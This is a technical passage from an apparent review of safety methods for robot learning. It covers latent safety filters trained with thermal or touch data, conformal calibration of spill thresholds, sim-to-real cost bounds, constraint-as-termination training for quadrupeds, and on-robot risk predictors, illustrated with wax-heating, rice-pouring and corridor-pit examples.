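A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hot plate. The wax counted as overheated when its average brightness in the thermal image exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 72°C. (The first version of the paper gave 77°C, which is above the range it stated for the thermal camera.) People steered the arm through 180 training runs in which it could only move up or down.

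The researchers trained three filters and tested each one 20 times. In every trial, the arm's ordinary policy was to hold the pan still over the plate, so the filter had to intervene.

| Input on the robot | Images the world model learned to reconstruct | Pan lifted | Thermal brightness at intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Camera | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Camera and thermal | Camera and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |
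| Camera | Camera and thermal | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |

The thermal camera supplied the failure labels for all three filters, so even the camera-only filter learned from a privileged signal, much as policies in Safety-Gymnasium learn from costs the simulator computes. The labels also shaped the world model during training, but the labels alone didn't produce a fallback policy that lifted the pan reliably. A label gives one bit per frame, while a thermal image shows how warm the wax is and whether it is getting warmer. The thermal target shapes the world model's internal state, as the alignment loss does in PIGDreamer. Unlike the distilled barrier filter, the deployed filter has no teacher's actions to copy.

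Kim and colleagues distinguish how to respond from when to respond. The camera-only filter intervened, but in 85% of trials its fallback policy then left the pan on the plate. The filter trained on thermal images always lifted the pan. However, it could not detect how hot the wax was, so it intervened earlier on average than the filter with a thermal camera, and its interventions were almost three times as spread out.

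To check how much the images reveal, the team estimated the mutual information between an image $X$ and the safety label $Y$, as a share of the total uncertainty about the label:

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)}=\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)}.$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. A value of 0 means that the image gives no information about the label, and 1 means that it fully determines the label. The true value is hard to compute, so the team trained a linear classifier on the output of the frozen image encoder. The classifier's cross-entropy can't be lower than $H(Y\mid X)$, so using it in place of $H(Y\mid X)$ gives a lower bound on the true value.

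In the wax task, the ordinary camera's images scored 0.22, the thermal images 0.80 and the two together 0.85. The encoder of the filter trained to predict thermal images scored 0.15. Thermal training therefore added no information about the hazard to the encoder's output, and it could not have, because the input was still an ordinary image. The drop from 0.22 to 0.15 may be noise, since the evaluation used only four held-out recordings.

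Mutual information is more revealing than accuracy, which can be high even when a model has little information about the danger. For the simulated vehicle, a classifier using ordinary images was right 86% of the time, but the mutual information was only 0.18. Similarly, the student that matched its teacher almost everywhere still entered every pit.

The estimate covers only single images, but the policy can act on its history. A robot that remembers when the pan went onto the plate can estimate the temperature from the elapsed time, which a single-image score does not measure. The fallback policy in this study had little chance to learn this, because each imagined training run started from five recorded frames, or less than two seconds.

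Training with thermal images probably improved the model's predictions of what actions do. A model trained this way but given only ordinary camera images as input scored an F1 of 0.943 when predicting safety 16 steps ahead, close to the 0.986 of the model with a thermal camera. F1 accounts for both missed dangers and false alarms. The model without thermal input can detect whether the pan is on the plate, and it has learned that wax warms there and cools when lifted. But the researchers acknowledge that their experiments can't distinguish better predictions of what actions do from a better internal description of the current situation.

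The wax task is also easier because lifting the pan is the safe response at every temperature, so a filter that can't read the temperature only has to lift early. This resembles the condition in *RAIL*, where a student can succeed without knowing the hidden state if its observation determines the right action. At the fork, the right action depends on whether there is a pit, so acting early doesn't help. No pan in the wax trials should have stayed on the plate, so a filter that always lifted immediately would also have scored 20 out of 20.

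Twenty trials are enough to distinguish a 15% success rate from a 100% one, but a filter that lifts the pan in all 20 could still have a true success rate as low as about 80%. Each condition also tested only one trained filter, the best of several saved versions, so the trials don't show how often training would produce a good filter.

A lift also does not mean that the pan stayed below the limit. If the brightness at which the filter with thermal training intervened followed a bell curve with the reported average and spread, about one in seven interventions would have come after the brightness had passed 0.75. The real distribution may be less spread out at the top, but the lift rate would not count late interventions as failures.

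### Pouring rice from an opaque bottle

In the rice task, a learned policy tilts a bottle that may or may not contain rice. The camera shows any spill but not the bottle's contents beforehand. One world model received only camera images, and the other also received touch-sensor readings. A run counted as a spill if more than five grains landed on the table.

The filter here uses a simpler rule, called model-predictive shielding. The policy proposes a chunk of actions lasting about a second. The world model predicts the resulting frames, and a classifier estimates the probability of a spill in each one. If the highest probability is below a threshold $\epsilon$, the arm carries out the first half of the chunk and the policy proposes a new one. Otherwise the arm stops.

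The two models had almost the same F1 scores on recorded test sequences, 0.988 and 0.991. But when the robot tilted full bottles, the camera-only model often failed to predict the spills. For many of the chunks that caused a spill, it predicted a lower spill probability than the touch model did.

Kim and colleagues therefore set the threshold by conformal calibration, a method that uses recorded failures to limit how often a filter misses new ones:

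1. They let the policy tilt a full bottle 50 times and found the action chunk that caused each spill.
2. For each of these chunks, they took the highest spill probability $p$ that the world model had predicted and computed the score $s=1-p$. A high score means that the model was confident and wrong.
3. They chose a target miss rate of $\alpha=0.12$ and sorted the scores from lowest to highest. With $n=50$ spills, the formula $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ picks out the 45th.
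4. They set $\epsilon$ to 1 minus that score, which is the sixth-lowest spill probability in the set.

A new spill that arises in the same way as the recorded ones is equally likely to take any of 51 places when ranked with them by predicted probability. The chance that its predicted probability falls below the sixth-lowest recorded one is therefore at most 6/51, or 11.8%. This bound holds for any world model, because a poor model gets a lower threshold. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the touch model.

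The team then ran each calibrated filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

| World model | Full bottle spilled | Empty bottle poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 7 of 50 (14%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
| Camera and touch | 7 of 50 (14%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

Both filters came close to the 12% target, but the camera-only filter also stopped most harmless pours. It allowed pours about equally often with full and empty bottles, as expected, since it can't tell them apart. Calibration only made it stop more often, while touch sensing made the other filter stop for the right bottles.

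The 12% is an average over many possible calibration sets. A threshold based on one set of 50 spills could plausibly have a true miss rate of about 5% to 22%. Stricter targets require more recorded failures, at least 999 for a guaranteed miss rate of 0.1%. Rice spills are easy to collect, but collisions with pedestrians would have to be simulated, and the guarantee would then hold only for situations that arise as they do in the simulator.

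The rice experiment provides less evidence about privileged training than the wax experiment because its better filter still used the touch sensor during the test. The experiment didn't include a filter that learned from touch and then ran on the camera alone. Such training could teach a model how often bottles are full, and perhaps make its probabilities more accurate, but it couldn't reveal what is in a particular bottle. The pit and the hidden pedestrian are also prediction gaps, so the encouraging wax result doesn't directly apply to them. The researchers also caution that they chose tasks in which they could control exactly what the camera missed, and that such gaps are harder to identify in more complex settings.

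### Hazards that a calibrated threshold misses

Calibration limits the total share of failures that a filter misses, but the misses can be concentrated in one kind of hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) demonstrate this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a ball must avoid the walls and a block whose position changes from run to run. The ball's sensors report its position and speed, and only the camera shows the block. The researchers calibrated three filters to miss at most 2% of hazards.

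| Where the safety labels entered training | Hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in a classifier added to the finished world model | 1.8 | 15.3 | 30.2 |
| Also in the world model | 2.1 | 11.6 | 31.8 |
| In a separate image encoder | 2.1 | 2.9 | 16.1 |

All three filters met the overall target within sampling error, but the one in the top row missed block hazards at more than seven times the target rate. Its world model had learned to predict the ball's motion but had discarded information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. This filter never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs.

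The separate encoder could recover the block because the block was in the images. In the wax task, the images lacked most of the information about temperature, and no encoder can restore that. The maze results come from a single environment, and two of the three designs had only one training run. They still suggest that a designer should measure the miss rate for hidden hazards separately and, if it is too high, calibrate on those hazards alone, although the filter will then refuse more safe actions.

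For some hidden quantities, no threshold is cautious enough. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) studies a cart that balances a pole and must stay on its track, using a filter whose latent state contains the pole's angle and turning rate but not the cart's position. Two runs that start with the pole at the same angle produce identical latent histories, yet one cart leaves the track after 1.8 seconds and the other leaves at the opposite end after 9 seconds. Any rule based only on the latent state and the actions gives the same answer in both runs. A fixed safety margin would have been enough if the hidden quantity settled within known bounds. Mutual information does not capture this difference, because it measures how much the latent state reveals about safety but not how the missing quantity changes over time.

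The cart example also shows a limitation of filters that adjust their caution while running. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious as the gap grows between the world model's predictions and what the robot then observes. This helps when a bad model makes visible mistakes. But in that example the model predicts the pole perfectly, so the errors stay at zero and the filter doesn't become more cautious as the cart runs off the track.

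## From simulator to hardware without a cost signal

Only the trained policy moves to the robot, without the simulator's cost label or the cost critic. With no measured cost, the Lagrange multiplier stops changing. The robot runs a fixed policy, tuned in training to the simulator's hazards and how often they occurred.

People can count failures themselves during tests, as in the barrier filter's hardware trials, but usually nobody does in everyday use. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, has an automatic monitor that reads the simulator's state, so an operator had to judge each run on a physical arm.

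### When pits become more common

At the fork, the best policy within the limit enters the corridor without looking half the time and looks first the other half. If a corridor has a pit with probability $q$, this policy's expected cost is $0.5q$. If 20% of corridors had pits in the simulator but 50% have them in the building where the robot works, the expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.25.

| Policy | Cost at 20% | Cost at 50% | Reward at 20% | Reward at 50% |
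|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look half the time, go in blind half the time | 0.1 | 0.25 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Always look | 0 | 0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Always go in blind | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Best policy within the limit at that frequency | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 7.6 |

The first policy now incurs two and a half times the permitted cost, and nothing on board measures the increase. Its reward falls by only 7%, so an engineer monitoring reward would see little wrong. For the policy that always enters without checking first, reward would not change.

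Training that ends exactly at the limit leaves no margin, since any pit frequency above 20% pushes the policy over the limit. Mixing frequencies during training doesn't create a margin. If half the simulated buildings have pits in 10% of corridors and half in 30%, the first policy averages a cost of 0.1 but incurs 0.15 in the more dangerous buildings. A designer could instead train for the worst frequency expected, say 50%. The policy would then go in blind only a fifth of the time. At the original frequency, it would earn 8.56 instead of 9.1, with a cost of 0.04.

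The policy that always looks needs no such adjustment, because it checks each corridor instead of relying on how common pits are. But its safety depends on the sensor. If the sensor misses one pit in ten, the policy's cost is 0.02 at the old pit frequency and 0.05 at the new one.

### A bound on the real cost

Engineers usually prepare for differences between simulator and reality with domain randomization. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, analyse when this keeps a robot within its cost limit. Each simulator has settings $\xi$, such as mass or motor strength, drawn at random. Ordinary domain randomization keeps the average cost over these simulators below the limit. The paper's lemma bounds the real cost of a policy $\pi$ by that average plus a term for the mismatch in dynamics:

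$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[C_{\xi}(\pi)\big]+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D_W(\hat p_\xi,p^\star)(s,a)\big].$$

Here $\hat p_\xi$ and $p^\star$ are the simulated and real dynamics. The Wasserstein distance $D_W$ is the smallest average distance the simulator's predicted next states must move to match the real ones. The inner average is over the situations the policy visits in simulation. $L_C$ is the most the expected future cost can change per unit of distance between two states.

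The proof replaces the simulated dynamics with the real ones one step at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by $D_W$ on average, so it changes the expected future cost by at most $L_C D_W$. Summing these changes over all discounted steps gives the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

That factor magnifies small errors. With $L_C=1$ and a mismatch of 0.01 per step, the extra term is 0.09 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.99 for $\gamma=0.99$. Hazards with sharp edges increase the term further because they raise $L_C$. If the expected cost rises from 0 to 1 within a centimetre of a pit's edge, $L_C$ is 100 per metre, and a prediction error of one millimetre per step adds 0.9 at $\gamma=0.9$.

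As and colleagues also construct a case where domain randomization stays within the cost limit in simulation but exceeds it in reality. An agent picks one of two actions. Each action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that gives neither. In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$ and the second with probability 0.5. In reality, both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$.

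With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the designer sets the limit at 4.95, exactly the simulated cost of the first action. Training picks that action because it has a higher reward, but its real cost is 5.4. Randomizing the simulator's settings doesn't help because every simulator has the same error.

### Penalising disagreement between simulators

Nobody can compute the mismatch term without data from the real robot, so As and colleagues replace it with something a simulator can supply. At each step, they give the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different settings and draw one next state from each. The penalty is the variance of these next states, added up over all coordinates:

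$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+w\sum_j \operatorname{Var}\big(s'_{1,j},\dots,s'_{n,j}\big).$$

The weight $w$ sets how cautious training is. Any algorithm for constrained problems can train on $\tilde c$ in place of $c$. A walking robot, for example, incurs an extra cost for movements whose outcome depends heavily on friction or motor strength, even if it never falls in simulation.

The policy provably meets the limit in reality if the penalty is at least as large as the worst mismatch term. A separate theorem addresses whether the variance is large enough. It bounds the mismatch by a multiple of the variance, plus two terms that shrink as $n$ grows and a term proportional to the distance between the average simulator and reality. Adding simulators doesn't reduce the last term, and its size can't be estimated from simulated data.

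In the two-action case, the simulators are identical, so all the variance comes from chance. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the variance is 0.2475 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, so the second action, which is safer, gets a slightly larger penalty. The penalty can still help, but only in the way that lowering the cost limit would.

### Hazards outside the bound

The lemma applies even if the policy cannot see every hazard. As et al. state it for policies that act on the current state and note that it extends to policies that use the history. If the simulator contains a hazard and assigns the correct cost to hitting it, the simulated cost includes those collisions whether or not the policy could see the hazard.

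However, the lemma assumes that simulator and reality share the same states, cost function and distribution of starting states. At the fork, the pit is either present or absent from the start. In either case, the agent moves the same way in both buildings, so the mismatch in dynamics is zero. The formula gives a bound of 0.1, but the real cost is 0.25.

A designer could make the bound cover the pits by having the simulator decide whether there is a pit only when the agent steps in. The change from 20% to 50% would then be a dynamics mismatch of 0.3 on half of the runs, which accounts for the extra cost of 0.15. But the variance penalty still wouldn't measure uncertainty about how often pits occur. With one draw from each simulator, the penalty depends only on the average probability of a fall. If that average is 0.3, the variance is 0.21 whether every simulator uses 0.3 or their probabilities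 vary widely around it.

No formulation's bound covers a hazard that is missing from the simulator, because the real cost function penalizes something that the simulated one does not. Comparing several simulators will not reveal the hazard if they all omit it. For example, if none of them includes glass doors, none will predict a collision with one.

### Tests on a race car and a quadruped

As et al. trained policies only in simulation, then ran each one five times on a remote-controlled race car or ten times on a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car incurred a cost for leaving its arena and for hitting any of three obstacles, with the collision cost proportional to its kinetic energy. The Go1 incurred a cost of 1 whenever a joint went beyond 75% of its limit. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit on both robots, while domain randomization met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded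 it on the real robots.

SPiDR's caution didn't noticeably reduce performance. The cautious car reached its target more reliably because it was less likely to overshoot. The Go1 followed its commands in every trial without falling. RAMU, an earlier robust method, succeeded in 12% of trials, but the comparison is uneven because RAMU trained without domain randomization.

On the car, the simpler remedy of training with a lower limit (7.5, or even zero) reduced the real cost but not enough, partly because the algorithm could not reach zero cost even in simulation. Another simpler remedy, widening the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, did not keep domain randomization within the limit in a separate simulated test.

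SPiDR stayed within the safety limit on all six simulated tasks where the dynamics differed between training and testing, while domain randomization did not meet it on any of them. The hardest task was a race car trained with a simplified motion model and tested with one that included tyre forces. On three walking and running tasks, eight or more simulators were enough to stay within the limit.

Another test used privileged information directly. A policy had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart using three small greyscale images, while the variance penalty was calculated from the true state. The policy met the limit under changed dynamics. The test ran only in simulation, and it doesn't address hidden hazards because the images show the cart and pole.

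Cost could be measured in both real-world tests. A motion-capture system tracked the car's position among fixed obstacles, and the Go1's own sensors measured its joint angles, which As and colleagues chose as the basis for the cost because the robot measures them reliably. They also used measured cost to choose the weight $w$. They recommend starting on the robot with the largest plausible weight and lowering it until the real cost approaches the limit. The first run can be safe without a cost signal if the starting weight is large enough, but the later adjustments need one.

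### Constraints as terminations

Some quadruped researchers enforce limits without a multiplier or a separate cost critic. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, introduced constraints as terminations, which takes away future reward when the robot violates a constraint. At each step, training computes

$$\delta=\max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\!\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,0,\,1\Big),$$

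where $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds constraint $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent violations. The algorithm multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$, but the simulated robot carries on moving. If $p_i^{\max}$ is 0.25 and the violation is half the recent maximum, the robot loses 12.5% of everything it would still have earned.

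Collisions of the knees or body and excessive foot forces have $p_i^{\max}=1$. For the other constraints, such as motor torque, the maximum rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore at first. When Chane-Sane and colleagues instead ended the reward after any violation, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always violates some constraint. With graded terminations, a simulated robot on flat ground exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained method that also earned less reward.

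They then tested the policies on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with weak motors, with 40 attempts at each of four obstacles. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts on average and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. On the hardest obstacle for its motors, a platform about as high as its body, it succeeded in 77.5% of attempts and exceeded the limit 1.1% of the time. During the test, the robot got the shape of the terrain from motion-capture cameras and a map of the course, information its own sensors could not provide.

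The method has no penalty weight that adjusts during training until the average cost meets the limit. At the fork, if a fall has termination probability $\delta$, the expected reward is $10-2\delta$ for going in blind and 8.2 for looking. A learner therefore goes in blind every time if $\delta$ is below 0.9 and looks every time if it is above. It reaches the best mixture of the two only by chance, so a designer who wants a particular average cost has to find the right setting by trial and error. The loss from a violation also cannot exceed the reward still to come, however serious the damage.

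### Reusing experience instead of copying actions

Outside the motion-capture room, a robot must find obstacles with its own camera. In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12 to do this in two stages, both using constraints as terminations. In the first, a privileged policy learned to climb, leap and crawl using an exact height map of the surrounding ground and the clearance under overhead obstacles. In the second, they recorded 2 million steps of this policy's behaviour, along with the depth images the robot's camera would have produced, and used this data to train a policy that receives only depth images and the robot's own joint and body measurements.

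The second policy learns from what followed each recorded action, rather than copying the actions, so it can choose different ones. It is trained with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions the policy did not choose itself. The algorithm takes half of each training batch from the recordings and half from the second policy's own runs. The recordings include the size of every constraint violation, so the algorithm can recompute the termination probabilities as training proceeds.

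At the fork, this works only because the training data includes the new policy's own runs. The teacher enters only clear corridors, so its recordings contain no falls. Suppose the new policy enters blind every time and training draws equally from both sources. For every 10 runs from each, the teacher enters 8 times and never falls, while the new policy enters 10 times and falls twice on average. A critic without the true state would therefore estimate the risk of entering at 2 in 18, or about 0.11, instead of 0.2. A critic given the true state avoids this error because it estimates the risk separately for corridors with and without a pit.

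Chane-Sane and colleagues give their critic the privileged terrain information, which they found made training faster and more stable. But this state-only critic doesn't receive the history of images, so it may undervalue a movement whose only benefit is a better view. They argue that a camera-based policy should gather information before crossing an obstacle, but they measured distance travelled and constraint violations, not whether the robot gathered information first.

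In simulation, the new policy performed about as well as the privileged one, though slightly worse on gaps. Students trained by behaviour cloning and DAgger often jumped too short or walked into the gap as if it were not there. On most levels, the new policy exceeded its torque limit less than 4% of the time and its body-tilt limit less than 10% of the time. These figures include only successful crossings, so they leave out falls. The behaviour cloning and DAgger students had similar violation rates when they succeeded, so reusing experience helped the new policy cross more obstacles but had little effect on how often it exceeded the limits during a successful crossing.

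Recordings from the constrained teacher were not enough to keep the new policy safe. In one variant, the second stage used these recordings but ignored the constraints. The resulting policy crossed more terrain but violated the constraints much more often. Violations therefore have to remain part of the training signal at every stage.

On the real Solo-12, the policy succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts to climb a 40-centimetre step, 14 of 20 leaps over a 35-centimetre gap and all 20 crawls under an obstacle. The policy respected its motor limits but probably drew more current than the battery could supply, and the team believes that this damaged the batteries over the course of the study. The simulator did not model this hazard, and no constraint limited battery current during training.

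A simpler way to reuse a simulator's damage signal is to discard bad demonstrations before copying the rest. *OopsieVerse* (2026) reports that removing high-damage demonstrations led students to complete more simulated household tasks safely, with little loss in overall completion. This filtering is weak against hidden hazards. If demonstrators at the fork enter without looking half the time and look first the other half, they still enter without looking in 44% of the demonstrations that remain after the falls are deleted. If they never look first, every remaining demonstration shows a safe entry without looking.

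### Risk predictors on the robot

Some newer systems keep a learned estimate of danger on the robot instead of discarding it after training. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds one to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The original model remains unchanged. A separate predictor uses the last three camera frames, the joint readings and the proposed action to estimate the probability and timing of hazards to the robot's body, such as collisions, and hazards to objects, such as drops.

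About once a second, a small policy called the decider reads these estimates. It can let the robot continue, save the current pose as a safe point, or move the arm back to a saved point and have the original model try again. The decider was trained in simulation with an asymmetric critic, which receives the decider's 49 input numbers plus seven hazard and outcome signals from the simulator. Including the decider's inputs avoids the main fault of a state-only critic. The decider first learns to copy a simple rule, which creates no imitation gap because the rule uses predicted risk instead of true hazards.

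Over 384 simulated runs per method, SafeLoop reduced hazards by 56% to 75%, depending on the model. With one model, the share of runs with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%. Task success barely changed (67.7% compared with 68.2%). Lou and colleagues also tested the system on three real tasks with 25 runs each, without further reinforcement learning for the decider. They report an overall reduction of roughly 70% across simulation and hardware. The reward penalised hazards but there was no cost limit, so these results don't show whether the system could meet one.

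The predictor still needed labels on real data. In simulation, its labels came from exact contacts and object positions, but for real recordings, people marked the hazards by hand. Lou and colleagues note that the decider can be reused only while the risk estimates remain calibrated, meaning that a hazard occurs in about 20% of the cases where the predicted risk is 20%. Checking this requires recorded failures, as conformal calibration does.

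At the fork, a predictor trained with pits in 20% of corridors assigns an unseen corridor a risk of 0.2. In a building where half the corridors have pits, the view is the same, so the predicted risk is still 0.2. If the decider moves the robot back only when the predicted risk exceeds 0.3, it never intervenes at the fork. Even when it does move the robot back, this restores the robot's pose but doesn't repair a broken glass, and another attempt from the same view may end the same way.

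### Learning on the robot

A robot that keeps learning after deployment could in principle correct for a change in hazards. *SLAC* (2025) builds caution into the robot's movements before this learning begins. The robot first learns a compact set of movements in simulation, with penalties for collisions, excessive force, and large or abrupt actions. It then uses those movements to learn its tasks in the real world. This discourages jerky motion without a cost label on the real robot, but it doesn't rule out a smooth, gentle step into a pit.

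Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give a stronger guarantee in exchange for a measured cost. Their method, SOOPER, begins with a cautious policy from a simulator or earlier data and explores while keeping that policy as a fallback. Before each action, it checks whether

$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau+\gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

The first term is the cost so far in this run. $\bar Q_c$ is a pessimistic prediction of the future cost if the robot takes the action and then switches to the cautious policy. It includes a penalty for uncertainty in the learned model. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Like Ho and colleagues' stricter rule, the check counts cost already incurred and rejects every blind entry at the fork.

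Wendl and colleagues prove that every learning episode then stays within the limit with high probability. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under all plausible dynamics, that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, and that the robot observes the full state and its costs. Suppose the limit is 5, the cost so far is 3 and the predicted remaining cost is 2.2. The total of 5.2 triggers the fallback. If the sensors missed 2 of the 3 units already incurred, the robot would calculate a total of 3.2 and continue.

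Missed costs distort the Lagrange multiplier in the same way. Suppose a robot at the fork updates its multiplier from a sensor that detects only half of its falls. At the original frequency, going in blind every time has a true cost of 0.2 but a measured cost of 0.1, exactly the limit, so the multiplier never rises to stop it. Replacing the sensor with a critic trained in the simulator is no better, because the critic still assigns a cost of 0.2 to each blind entry after the true risk has risen to 0.5. If a failure leaves no visible trace, as when wax overheats, even a perfect camera cannot measure its cost.

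Pits are easier, because the robot can find them by looking instead of falling in. In 20 looks, it would find about 4 pits at the old frequency and about 10 at the new one. An alarm that sounds at 8 or more pits would give a false alarm about 3% of the time and detect the change about 87% of the time. A robot that looks in half of its runs would need about 40 runs to get 20 looks, and at the new frequency it would fall into about 10 pits in the other 20 runs. A robot that always looks would collect the same evidence in 20 runs without falling. In each new building, the robot could look on every run until it had counted few enough pits to start entering without looking, provided that it kept the count between runs.
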